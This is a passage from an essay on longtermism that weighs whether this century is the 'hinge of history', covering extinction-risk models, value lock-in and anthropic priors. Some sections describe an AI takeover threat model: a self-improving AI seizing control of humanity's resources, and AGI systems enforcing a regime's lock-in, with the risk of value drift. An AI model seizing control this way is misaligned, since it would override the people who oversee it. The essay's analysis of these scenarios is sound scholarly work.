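- No bad actor ever controls it.
- No unknown danger appears that nobody has prepared for.

Bernard doubts several of these. Attacking with a pathogen may always be easier than defending against one. The AI would then have to watch everybody, which people might refuse to accept. AI could also make some dangers worse, for instance by speeding up an arms race.

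If all 18 premises are necessary and independent and each has a 75% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 0.56%. At 50% each, it is 0.00038%. Bernard offers these figures only as an illustration. The premises are correlated, since an AI able to defeat all other risks could probably defeat a misaligned AI too, and some may not be necessary. The 18 premises also support a broader conclusion, that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable. Only eleven of them are about risk. The other seven include claims about animal welfare, digital minds and the ethics of future lives, most of which have no bearing on whether risk will fall. At 75% each, the eleven would have a joint probability of about 4% if independent, and more if positively correlated.

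### Whether a later fall is an extravagant assumption

Readers of Thorstad's earlier post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), questioned whether he was right to treat a fall in risk as the surprising possibility. One commenter argued that risk must have been low for most of the past, or we would not be here. The commenter saw no reason to think that, if risk is high now, it is much more likely to stay high than to fall. The claim that risk is high today is more surprising than the claim that it will fall, and Thorstad grants the former for the sake of argument.

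Another commenter replied that Thorstad doubts something narrower, a short period of danger followed by very low risk. If risk rises steadily, swings slowly up and down, or makes rare sudden jumps, high risk now usually means high risk for a long time. The first commenter admitted overlooking the swings, but still thought that general considerations could not make a fall in risk astronomically unlikely. Both had a point, and the second commenter also sensibly concluded that such an exercise has little value without a close look at the technologies behind the risk.

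Other comments concerned the assumption of constant risk. One reader thought it should be much harder to kill 10²⁰ people than 10¹⁰, because everyone has to die for humanity to go extinct. But if a single person can destroy everything, a larger population is at greater risk, since it will contain more people who want to. Thorstad answered that humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if risk keeps falling fast enough, which in most models means exponentially or faster. A slower decline can be enough. If the risk were 1/4 this century, 1/9 in the next, 1/16 in the one after and so on, humanity would have an even chance of lasting for ever. If it were 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, extinction would be certain in the long run.

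A donor doesn't need to be confident of any of this. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the one-century version of the time of perils, and otherwise expects a constant risk of one in six, should value the 1% cut at about 1.7v, which is still far more than 0.01v. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another critique of Thorstad, makes a related argument, quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. This kind of uncertainty can justify spending on safety, but it does not make the hinge hypothesis probable, since the donor in the example still thinks there is a 90% chance that this century is no more important than the next.

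### How one event could fix the future

Value lock-in could make a century pivotal even if extinction was never likely. On Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view, as MacAskill describes it, someone builds an AI system that can improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next one, and within days or weeks it may be more intelligent than all of humanity combined. It can then control the human species and all the resources within reach. Those resources are used according to people's values if people have given the system their own, and otherwise according to the system's goals. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that this is "probably the last challenge we will ever face", whether or not humanity succeeds.

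Shulman suggested a more general version to MacAskill, which requires only that one generation learn to engineer the motives of the next, as in C. S. Lewis's example. It could do so through AI, genetic engineering or better brainwashing, and no single system would have to take over.

Whether a dangerous century is pivotal depends heavily on how long its effects last. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, counts a feature of the world as locked in if it is stable for centuries or longer. A regime that lasted 500 years would meet this definition and still leave almost all of a billion-year future open. MacAskill's Forethought essay uses a stricter test, which requires that the event could easily have gone another way, that its effects last for a large part of civilisation's lifetime, and that they change how good we should expect the distant future to be.

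No regime so far has come close to this. Rulers die, they cannot choose their successors' values, and their institutions drift away from what they intended. MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with at least the broad abilities of a human mind, could remove each of these limits. A dominant government that wanted to preserve its constitution could train an AGI to understand and enforce it, then put the AGI in charge of the army and the police. It could store copies in several places in case one was destroyed. As the working systems learned and changed, the government could check that they were still loyal by reloading the original and consulting it on what the constitution was meant to say.

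Rulers themselves might also last, for example by uploading their minds. MacAskill imagines Stalin doing this in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Most new minds would probably be AI systems whose goals their makers could choose, so a dictator could design citizens never to rebel and would not need to spy on them.

A regime also has to survive shocks from outside. New inventions have often brought down old orders, but they would stop once society had discovered nearly everything it could. Foreign rivals would not matter if one power ruled the world, or if defence had become so much easier than attack that conquest was impossible. With defence that strong, whoever first claimed a star system might keep it for ever.

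### Whether lock-in could last

The new rulers would not need all of these tools at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its position for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Because the periods double, 27 of them cover more than a billion years. But the government has to succeed in every period. With a 90% chance each time, it has about a 6% chance of getting through all 27, and with a 99% chance it has about 76%. Lasting lock-in therefore requires a hazard rate that keeps falling, as does humanity's long-term survival.

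History is weak evidence on whether lock-in is possible. Among many past attempts to entrench power, MacAskill cites the crusade of 1209 to 1229 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France that had disappeared from Europe by 1350, and the purges of Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot. These cases show that many rulers would use the tools for lock-in if they had them, but also that such victories are easily lost, since none of these rulers permanently fixed the values of later generations. MacAskill replies that constant change in the past doesn't imply constant change in the future. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in a slot. The comparison explains how lock-in could happen, but it gives no reason to think that history behaves this way.

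The strongest technical doubt is whether the AGI enforcing a lock-in would hold to its makers' goals. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and they shift with experience. If an AGI's values are similar, they could drift as it learned. Reloading an old copy would reveal some of this drift, but the old copy would have to judge situations nobody had imagined when it was trained. It might misjudge them, or its makers might never have given it quite the right goals. An AGI with the wrong goals could still lock in a future its makers didn't want.

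MacAskill expects, without claiming certainty, that the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes differ) will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that reduction to events other than extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is consistent with very different views about how pivotal this century is. There might be a one-in-three chance that events this century settle nearly everything and a two-in-three chance that they settle nothing, or they might be certain to remove about a third of the variance. If they are certain to remove a third, events in a later century could settle more only by removing over half of the remaining variance.

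Human extinction may change the long-run future less than it seems to. Thorstad's model assigns no value to anything that happens afterwards, but MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually. If none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If these civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than it appears. By the same reasoning, an AI takeover mostly changes who controls the future, so whether it is a disaster depends on how the AI's values compare with ours.

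The value lock-in argument rests on fewer claims about extinction than the time of perils argument, but it needs several others. The technology has to arrive this century, someone has to use it to keep control, and that control has to last. The possible winners must also differ enough in their values for it to matter who wins. Finally, people today must be able to affect the outcome in a direction they can predict. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests ways to try, such as stopping democracies from turning autocratic and making it harder for existing autocracies to entrench themselves with AI.

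Even if lock-in happens this century, an earlier century might have helped determine what gets locked in. MacAskill considers a future in which the United States is the first to build superintelligent AI and sets up world-governing institutions based on the liberal values of its constitution. The country's founders would then have shaped the long-term future in the 18th century.

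## Treating ourselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live

If events in this era are about to settle the future, people alive today have more influence than almost anyone else ever will. MacAskill's main argument against this conclusion starts from how few people in all of history could be in that position, and how unlikely we were to be among them. It does not depend on the details of AI, pathogens or any other danger.

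### A chance of m in n

The argument rests on Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, the principle that one should reason as if drawn at random from all the observers in one's reference class. Here the class is everyone who will ever live. If there are n such people, and m of them are the most influential, the prior probability of being among the m is m/n. This prior is uniform because it gives everyone the same chance.

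The rule seems obvious for everyday properties. Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so MacAskill's prior probability of being one of its 100 funniest is 1 in 54,000. In an example from Mogensen, each of a host's twenty guests should start with a 5% probability of being the one the host admires most. The prior also changes sensibly with the size of the group. In the comments on his 2019 post, MacAskill puts the prior for being the funniest person in Scotland at 1 in 5 million, in Britain at 1 in 65 million and in the world at 1 in 7.5 billion. The probabilities for all the members of a group add up to 1, as they should, since somebody has to be the funniest. Under Ord's alternative, which is based on the rule of succession and favours early centuries, the probabilities do not always add up to 1.

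Like any prior, this one can move with evidence. A Scottish comedian who fills theatres should put her chances far above 1 in 54,000.

### How many people are still to come

The other premise is that the future population may be enormous. The Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years. Even at a billion people per century, about a tenth of today's level, MacAskill calculates that 10,000 trillion people are still to come. The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars, and settling 0.1% of them at the same density would bring the total to a trillion trillion. He counts another eight billion galaxies within reach.

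If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion are, the chance is one in a hundred million, which MacAskill compares to winning the lottery. His argument doesn't depend on which figure is right, because both are tiny.

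In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he had counted centuries instead of people. He assumed civilisation could last at most a trillion years, until roughly when the last stars will form, and gave it a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. A trillion years is 10 billion centuries, so he expected at least a million centuries and set the prior for this one at 1 in a million. He then considered only the first tenth of that period, since later centuries have fewer people left to influence, which raised the prior to 1 in 100,000.

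### Averaging over short and long futures

William Kiely, a commenter on the 2019 post, noticed that these probabilities do not sum to 1, as they should. The post allows for up to 10 billion centuries. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being the most influential, the total is 10,000.

Mogensen traces the mistake to the order of two steps. Let N be the number of centuries from this one to the last. If we knew that N was n, the self-sampling assumption would give this century a 1/n chance of being the most influential of them. We don't know N, so we have to work out 1/n for every possible length and average the results, weighted by how likely each length is:

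Pr(this century is the most influential) = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

The 2019 post averaged the possible lengths of the future and then took the reciprocal, 1/E(N). This is never larger than E(1/N) and is often far smaller, because very long futures dominate E(N), while E(1/N) depends mostly on short futures, where 1/n is large.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is the last century and a 90% chance that a million more will follow. Mogensen's formula gives

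0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000,001 ≈ 10%

The expected number of centuries is about 900,000, so the other method gives roughly one in a million. The two answers differ by a factor of about 90,000, although both are based on the same beliefs about the future.

The gap appears even if this century is no more dangerous than any other. Kiely considered a case where every century carries a 1% risk of extinction, up to a limit of a thousand centuries. If n is the number of centuries the future lasts, the average of n is about a hundred, so one over the average is 1%, but the average of 1/n is 4.65%.

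Mogensen also does the calculation for people rather than centuries, supposing a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people still to live is then at least 1 in 77,000. This is low because a million people are a small part of even one generation, but it is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

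Counting people in the past would lower the prior further. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential of all time cannot be higher than 1 in 100,000. Mogensen argues that this doesn't help MacAskill, because someone deciding whether to spend or save needs to compare the present with the future, and because MacAskill himself thinks that people today have more influence than anyone before them.

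### What the 10% is worth

MacAskill accepted Kiely's correction but thought it made little difference to his conclusion. In the toy case, more than 99.99% of the 10% comes from the world that ends this century, where this century is the most influential one left because no others follow. If a million more centuries follow, its chance of being the most influential is still one in a million. MacAskill argued that being the most influential person in a small world matters far less than being the most influential in a vast one, and that longtermists care only about the vast case. So he proposed assuming a vast future and applying the uniform prior within it. The note he added to the post in March 2020 and his later definition of HH both do this.

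Kiely objected that a world's total population can turn out small because the people in it failed. If this century brings a danger that people could overcome, those who die out had the power to create a vast future but didn't use it. A longtermist can't dismiss their world as unimportant, since more effort there might have saved that future. Mogensen's repaired version of HH requires only a vast expected population, so such worlds can satisfy it and the prior is no longer tiny.

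Kiely's reply is right about the small world, but it also has a consequence for the large one. Suppose that people now can reduce the 10% risk, and that no later century has as much at stake. Then this century is the most influential in both worlds, because the people who survived it had the same chance to secure the next million centuries as the people who did not. The probability of the hinge hypothesis would be close to 100%, not 10%. Someone who applies the uniform prior gives this century a one-in-a-million chance in the surviving world, and so must think that the danger is almost certainly beyond anyone's control or that a later century will offer even more influence. Mogensen's formula corrects the averaging but keeps the 1/n for each length of future, and most of the disagreement is about that 1/n.

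But if no one can control the 10% risk, this century ranks first only in the sense that it would if an unstoppable burst of radiation were coming. A donor still needs to know how much of the 10% people can influence.

### A prior that left almost no room for extinction

In a November 2020 reply to MacAskill, Buck Shlegeris worked out what the 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years implies about the risk of extinction. If every century is equally dangerous, the risk can be only about 1 in a billion per century. If only one century in every million carried any risk, the risk in each of those could still be only about 0.1%. A serious risk of extinction is one of the main ways for a century to be pivotal, so a strong presumption against pivotal centuries implies a strong presumption against dangerous ones too.

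Shlegeris would instead start from today's risk and infer how long civilisation will last, because we know more about the risk. Nuclear weapons alone might carry a risk of 0.1% per century. If later centuries are similar, humanity can expect to last about a thousand centuries. Believing that our time is typical would then be a reason to expect a short future rather than to think the present is safe.

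Ord had made a related objection in the comments on the 2019 post, which was that MacAskill's method seemed to rule out extinction or permanent lock-in next century almost regardless of the evidence. Yet a 0.01% chance that humanity lasts a trillion years is compatible with a 50% chance that it dies out in the next hundred.

MacAskill's revised version avoids this objection. It gives this century a 1/n chance if civilisation lasts n centuries, and makes no assumption about how likely any n is. Shlegeris accepted this and apologised for misreading the March 2020 note. But the revised argument can no longer give anyone a reason to lower their estimate of the chance of extinction this century, because it applies only after they have assumed a vast future.

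### The surprise of being early

Shlegeris's other objection applies to the revised version too. He thinks the hinge hypothesis looks suspicious mostly because of how early we live, not because of the idea that early people matter.

Suppose again that a trillion trillion people will live. The chance that a randomly chosen person is among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion. If 10 billion people live in the most influential century, the chance of being one of them is 1 in 100 trillion, only ten times lower. If humanity has a vast future, we already know that the first coincidence, living this early, has happened. Anyone who accepts it on historical and astronomical evidence has accepted nearly all of the improbability in the hinge hypothesis.

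The chance that ours is the most influential century depends on how likely that century was to come early. If it was certain to fall within the first 100 billion lives, and our century accounts for a tenth of those lives, the chance is 10%. If there was only a 10% chance that it would come so early, the figure falls to 1%. To get back to 1 in 100 trillion, someone has to think there was only a 1 in 10 trillion chance that it would come that early. The uniform prior therefore requires extreme confidence that early times are no more important than others, even though it looks modest because it treats nobody as special.

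Shlegeris gives several reasons to expect early times to matter more. When there were very few humans, a volcanic eruption could have killed them all, and the usual "time of perils" arguments about space settlement and dangerous technology also favour early times. Someone could find these reasons plausible before learning the date, because none of them depends on our being alive now. Other reasons, particularly the growth of knowledge, suggest that influence will come late, and a commenter on Shlegeris's post could not tell which would dominate. But being uncertain which dominates is enough to raise the prior enormously. A prior of 1%, which seems low for an ordinary claim, is a trillion times higher than 1 in 100 trillion.

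MacAskill agreed that earlier generations should get more weight, and did not think it mattered much whether one builds this into the prior or treats it as evidence. In 2019 he counted how early we live in history among several general arguments for the hinge hypothesis. Together these arguments raised his probability for the hypothesis from about 1 in 100,000 to between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called made up and very unstable.

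The case for saving also implies that we are in an unlikely position. If money can grow for thousands of years, the first people able to invest it can do far more good than nearly everyone after them, just by being early. A commenter on the 2019 post and Shlegeris both point out that a random draw would be very unlikely to be one of these people. A donor who distrusts any claim to an exceptional position should therefore distrust this one too.

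### A short future

If we are a random draw, our early position needs an explanation. A commenter on the 2019 post listed three possibilities. We may have been extremely lucky. We may not be early at all, because the future is short or because we live in a simulation. Or early people may have no special influence, in which case our position would be just as strange but less important.

The case for a short future, known as the doomsday argument, is associated mainly with Brandon Carter and John Leslie. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, illustrates it with two possible histories, one with 100 billion people and the other with 100 trillion. You are roughly the 60 billionth person to be born. The chance that a random person has this birth rank is 1 in 100 billion in the short history and 1 in 100 trillion in the long one, so learning your rank multiplies the odds of the short history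 by 1,000 (the Bayes factor). If you had given the short history a probability of 5%, or odds of 1:19, its odds would rise to 1,000:19, a probability of about 98%.

MacAskill used the random draw as a reason to doubt that we are unusually influential. But if we apply it consistently, it is first a reason to doubt that humanity will last. If humanity's history is short, we might well be among the most influential people from now on, but HH would be false because it requires a vast future.

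Few people accept the doomsday argument, because a person's birth rank seems far too trivial to support such a strong conclusion about humanity's fate.

### Giving extra weight to populous worlds

The self-indication assumption is one way to avoid this conclusion. It holds that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If one hypothesis has a thousand times as many observers as another, you multiply its prior odds by a thousand. In Mogensen's example, this raises the odds in favour of the long history from 19:1 to 19,000:1. Learning your birth rank then divides them by a thousand, which exactly cancels the increase, so you still think there is a 5% chance that humanity will end soon.

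The earlier toy case shows how this affects the hinge hypothesis. Suppose this is the first century in history, there is a 10% chance it is also the last, and otherwise a million more will follow, all with the same population. If they do follow, each century is equally likely to be the most influential.

| Assumptions and evidence | Chance that history ends this century or, if the date is unknown, that it has only one century | Chance that we live in the most influential century |
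|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone, date unknown | 10% | 10% |
| Self-sampling alone, once we learn that we live in the first century | 99.999% | 99.999% |
| With self-indication, date unknown | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 900,000 |
| With self-indication, once we learn that we live in the first century | 10% | 10% |

If someone accepts self-indication and has no idea when they are living, their chance of living in the most influential century is exactly one over the expected number of centuries. Self-indication gives a history of n centuries n times the weight, which cancels the 1/n in Mogensen's formula and leaves 1/E(N), the formula he rejects. But we know the date, and taking it into account returns the answer to 10%, nearly all of it from the world that ends this century.

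MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption and says that his argument still holds under it. He is right about the part that concerns long futures. If history lasts n centuries, the chance of living in the most influential one is 1/n with or without self-indication, because the assumption changes only the weights given to different possible lengths of history. But self-indication also makes our earliness much less mysterious. It gives long histories enough extra prior weight to offset the low chance of finding ourselves near the beginning of one. Luck is then an adequate explanation for our early date, which is no longer evidence for a short future.

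Bostrom illustrates an awkward consequence of the principle with the story of a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the fundamental theory of the universe down to two candidates, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between the two when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Most people think the philosopher has made a mistake, but it is hard to identify the mistake without giving up the reply to the doomsday argument.

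### When importance replaces birth rank

Mogensen argues that a second version of the doomsday argument survives self-indication. It replaces birth rank with importance, which he measures by the largest expected difference, good or bad, that a person could make to the value of human history. Suppose that 10 billion people live through the time of perils and that nobody else is as important. They make up 10% of everyone in the short history, but only 0.01% in the long one. Again, learning that you are one of them favours the short history by a factor of 1,000, which raises a 5% probability of early extinction to 98%.

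Self-indication can cancel a factor of 1,000 only once, and Mogensen thinks it has already done so by the time we consider our importance. Each of us knows "I am here now", and knows that exactly one person occupies this place and moment in either history. This alone favours the short history by a factor of 1,000, and self-indication cancels that factor. Our birth rank adds nothing more, because being here already implies that we were born before anyone who exists only in the long history. But it does not imply that we are more important than those people, so our importance is new evidence that self-indication cannot cancel.

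This works only if our importance is still surprising once we know when we live. In Mogensen's example, the same 10 billion people are important in both histories. Anyone who knew their own birth rank, and which ranks fell in the time of perils, could already tell whether they were one of the important people. Mogensen allows that a more informative description of our place in time might have this effect, although "I am here now" does not. The argument's strength therefore depends on Shlegeris's question of whether early people would probably be important in any long history. If so, learning that we are important adds little to learning that we are early. The argument has much more force if importance could have fallen anywhere.

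He also looks for ways to avoid the conclusion that humanity will soon die out. If the risk stayed high, our century would be less special, but humanity would still soon die out. The risk might instead fall for a very long time and rise again when the stars burn out. Our level of danger could then be close to the average, but we would still be unusually important because far fewer lives would be at stake at the end.

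The remaining option is that we have almost no power over the outcome. The problems may be so large and complicated that our actions make no real difference, just as the dinosaurs could do nothing about the asteroid. Mogensen is unsure but leans towards this answer. If it is right, the present era would be pivotal but nobody in it would be influential, which would weaken the case for spending now as much as a low prior does.

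### Simulations of important times

People in the future might run detailed simulations of their past, and would probably choose the important parts, just as historians today write far more about the industrial revolution than about fourth-century Indonesia. MacAskill argued in 2019 that someone who seems to live at the most influential time is therefore much more likely to be in a simulation than someone who seems to live at an ordinary one. A simulation probably has a short future, and preventing an extinction inside it might achieve very little, since whoever runs it could start another. So evidence that we live at the most influential time should not greatly raise the probability that we both live then and can affect a vast future.

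A commenter put numbers on this, giving a prior of 0.1% to the hinge hypothesis, 10% to our living in a simulation, and 1% to the arguments for the hinge being convincing but mistaken. The commenter assumed that we would certainly seem to live at the hinge if any one of these were true. Given that we do seem to, the probabilities become 0.9% for the hinge hypothesis, 90% for the simulation and 9% for mistaken arguments. But this result depends almost entirely on the 10% prior for the simulation. If that prior is 0.1% instead, mistaken arguments get 83% and the other two about 8% each. One reader thought even 0.1% far too high, and MacAskill was reluctant to conclude that he lived in a simulation when the arguments for the hinge might just be weak.

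Carl Shulman replied that simulations would do little to reduce the importance of acting well. Suppose that people at the real hinge of history can affect 10⁶⁰ future people, and that their lives are later simulated 10⁵⁰ times. Almost everyone who has their experiences is in a simulation and can affect only a few lives. But the real people and their copies think alike, so if any of them adopt a policy of working to protect the future, all of them do. The real people following that policy would still affect about 10¹⁰ times as many lives as were simulated. Shulman granted that his reply would fail if most of the value in history were inside simulations.

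MacAskill still thought that simulations could change what we should do. If the most influential time is simulated a thousand times as often as the twentieth most influential, but is less than a thousand times as influential, it may be better to act as if we live at the twentieth. Another commenter attributed this to combining self-sampling with causal decision theory, which counts only what your own action causes. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. One contains a person at the most influential time and 1,000 simulated copies of them, and the other contains only a real person at a less influential time. With self-sampling alone, you have a 50% chance of being the real person in the second world, but only about a 0.05% chance of being the real person in the first. If you then count only what your own action causes, the less influential time dominates your choice.

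The self-indication assumption removes this imbalance. The first world has 1,001 times as many observers, so it gets 1,001 times the weight, and you are equally likely to be either of the two real people. You should therefore do whatever would be best at the more influential time. Evidential decision theory, in which you also count what your choice tells you about the choices of people who think like you, leads to the same conclusion without self-indication. Self-indication does not make simulations less likely, however, because simulated people are observers too, and worlds with many of them also get extra weight.

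## Priors that favour early centuries

MacAskill's random draw gives the first century and the millionth the same chance of being the most influential. Toby Ord objected to this in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. He agreed that no available evidence could overcome a prior that low, but he disputed the prior itself. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, and either would stop any later century from being decisive. A century can therefore be decisive only if no such event happened earlier, which gets less likely the later the century comes.

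For example, if the hazard rate is a constant 1% per century, the event has a 1% chance of happening in the first century and about a 1 in 2.3 million chance of happening in the thousandth.

Nobody knows the real hazard rate, so Ord starts from a formula for events whose rate is constant but unknown.

### Deriving the rule of succession

The formula is Laplace's rule of succession. As Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, explain, Laplace treated every possible value of the unknown rate as equally likely. Call the rate p. The chance of n periods without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, and averaging this over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives

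∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the chance of n + 1 periods without the event is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1), the chance of n quiet periods, gives the chance that the next period is quiet if the first n were, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that the event happens in the next period is therefore 1/(n + 2). It starts at 1/2, falls to 1/3 after one quiet period and reaches 1/12 after ten, because each quiet period is evidence against high values of p.

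Ord thinks that rates near 0 or 1 are more likely than rates in between. He prefers a prior named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, whose graph is shaped like a bucket, with density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). After n quiet periods, the density is proportional to

p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(n − 1/2)

This is a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and n + 1/2. Its mean, the first parameter divided by the sum of the two, is 1/(2n + 2). That is about half of Laplace's figure because Jeffreys's prior puts more weight on rates close to zero.

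*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If none of them contained an extinction or lock-in event, the chance of one this century is 1 in 2,002 with Laplace's prior and 1 in 4,002 with Jeffreys's. Both are far above MacAskill's figures of 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000.

Ord describes his prior as giving each order of magnitude of time an equal chance of containing the event, so that centuries 1 to 10 count for as much as centuries 10 to 100. Under Laplace's rule, these chances are roughly equal only if each is calculated assuming the event has not happened earlier. After ten centuries without the event, the chance that it happens by the hundredth is 89%, and after a hundred centuries without it, the chance that it happens by the thousandth is 90%. But at the start, the first ten centuries have a 91% chance of containing the event, which leaves 9% for all later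 centuries combined.

### Counting people instead of centuries

Ord thinks we should measure time in human lives rather than centuries. He estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. On this measure, the next century is about a twentieth as long as human history so far, so the chance of a pivotal event in it is about 5% with Laplace's prior or 2.5% with Jeffreys's.

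Measuring the past in human lives rather than calendar years raises the estimate a hundredfold without any new evidence about the dangers. When an event hasn't happened over a long past, Laplace's rule puts its probability at roughly the length of the coming period divided by the length of the past. Our species had a tiny population for most of its 200,000 years, so those years contain only a small share of the lives lived. Another commenter measured history in years of life lived, which also accounts for people living longer now, and got a chance of between 1 in 14 and 1 in 7.

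Whether to count years or people depends on what causes the event. An asteroid is no more likely to hit the Earth when more people live on it, so counting years suits natural disasters. If the danger comes from things people do, such as inventing weapons or founding regimes, a century with more people offers more chances for something decisive to happen. Ord is mainly worried about dangers of this kind, which favours counting people. But his count gives a hunter-gatherer's life as much weight as a weapons scientist's as evidence about whether humanity can destroy itself.

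MacAskill agreed that there was a strong case for counting people, but argued that while a populous century is more likely to be important, each person in it is likely to have less influence. He preferred to change the claim to "I am among the 100,000 most influential people ever". Even if only 100 billion people ever lived, a uniform prior would make the chance of that 1 in a million.

On Ord's figures, ordinary evidence would be enough to make the hypothesis a serious possibility, because a Bayes factor of just over 2 raises the probability from 5% to 10%. Reaching 10% from a prior of 1 in 2,002 would take a factor of about 220.

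### Gott's method

Ord noted that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's method for predicting how long things last leads to the same kind of prior. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) traces the idea to a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. He saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he reasoned that there was a 50% chance it fell in the middle half of the wall's life. At the start of that half, the wall would have three times its current age left, and at the end it would have a third of its current age left. Gott therefore told a friend that there was a 50% chance the wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

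For a 95% chance, the range widens to between 1/39 and 39 times the present age. Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), which applies it to our own species. His later article gives the result as between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

More generally, the chance that something lasts for at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). A century is 1/2,000 of humanity's present age, so the chance that humanity ends within the next century is 1 in 2,001, which is almost exactly Laplace's answer.

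The small difference comes from cutting time into separate periods. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists estimating the chance that a region with no earthquakes in the past decade will have none in the next. The one who counts in decades gets 2/3, while the one who counts in years gets 11/21, or 52%. As the periods get shorter, the answer approaches 1/2. Sevilla and Erdil propose a replacement that does not depend on the unit. After a time T without an event, the chance of a further time t without one is 1/(1 + t/T), which is Gott's formula.

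In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves accepts that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives, but he thinks this does not justify Gott's predictions. It applies to things whose age we do not know. Once we know how old something is, the prediction depends on our prior beliefs about how long such things last. Gott's formula follows only if that prior falls off as 1/T², where T is the total duration. Caves shows that using this prior amounts to assuming that no timescale is more natural than any other.

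Dogs have a natural timescale. In 1999, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of reaching twice its present age, so Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six dogs over ten years old, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Caves would have won all six bets, but Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that his rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list.

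Caves concedes that Gott's rule is the best available when nobody can identify a timescale. Ord's prior has the same 1/n² shape when it is based on Laplace's rule, so it also relies on the assumption that no timescale can be identified. That assumption is reasonable for someone who knows only how long humanity has lasted, but less so for someone with a view on how long mammal species usually survive or when advanced AI will arrive.

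The link with Gott also shows that a high chance of a pivotal century need not make HH likely, since HH requires a vast future. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so Gott's rule gives only a 1 in 10 trillion chance that the total will reach a trillion trillion. Gott put humanity's chance of colonising the Galaxy at about one in a billion. A commenter complained that Ord's prior made great influence likely only because it made a short future likely, and so gave no support to work on existential risk.

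Ord replied that, under Gott's rule, the expected number of future people is infinite. A future ten times as large is a tenth as likely, so every order of magnitude adds the same amount to the expected number, and with no upper limit on population the sum is infinite. He admitted that this result might be brittle, because if the total population could not exceed 10¹⁰⁰, the expected total would be about 20 trillion, roughly 200 times the number of people so far.

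### What the rule gets wrong about superlatives

MacAskill's general worry was that Ord had made an extraordinary claim look ordinary. The claim is that almost everything about the fate of the universe gets decided at one moment, that this moment is now, and that hardly anyone has noticed. MacAskill compared a prior that makes this unsurprising to a rabbit pulled out of a hat. He then raised several specific objections, using Laplace's version for simplicity.

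One was that the rule gives absurd answers about other superlatives. The first human would have to be 50% sure of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions more were coming. Suppose instead that there will be exactly three people, and each asks how likely they are to be the most influential. The rule gives a total of

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

But one of the three has to be the most influential, so the probabilities should add up to 1. The missing quarter is the chance that a one-off event does not happen in any of three trials. That outcome is possible for extinction, which all three generations might avoid, but not for a ranking, where one of them must come first. Another commenter pointed out that the rule would give strange answers for the hottest day on Earth or the year with the highest share of Americans named Zach.

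Ord agreed that he would not use the rule for an arbitrary superlative, such as the strongest person ever, when the total population is known. He would use it if the population was radically uncertain, because there might never be a thousandth person, so the first is much more likely than the thousandth to be the strongest ever. He would also use it if one occurrence rules out later ones.

This brought them back to the fact that they were assigning priors to different propositions. MacAskill warned that treating cases as equally likely for several propositions at once leads to contradictions, so people should do it for very few. He applied it to the ranking by influence because exactly one person is the most influential, however many people there turn out to be, whereas nobody knows in advance how often a civilisation locks in its values.

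MacAskill and Ord are each right about their own proposition but, as Ord pointed out, the two are connected. If Ord's 5% is correct for the event, the chance that this century is the most influential is 5% times the chance that such an event would make it so, plus the chance that it is the most influential for some other reason. MacAskill's uniform prior ignores the connection with extinction, while Ord's figure needs this further calculation before it can be used as an estimate of influence.

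### Where to start counting, and what to count

Laplace's rule needs a starting date. MacAskill suggested six, from the origin of mammals to the dawn of the information age, and each gives a different prior. Starting with agriculture, about 10,000 years ago, gives this century a chance of about 1%. Starting five million years ago, the earliest of Karnofsky's dates for the first humans, gives it a chance of 1 in 50,002.

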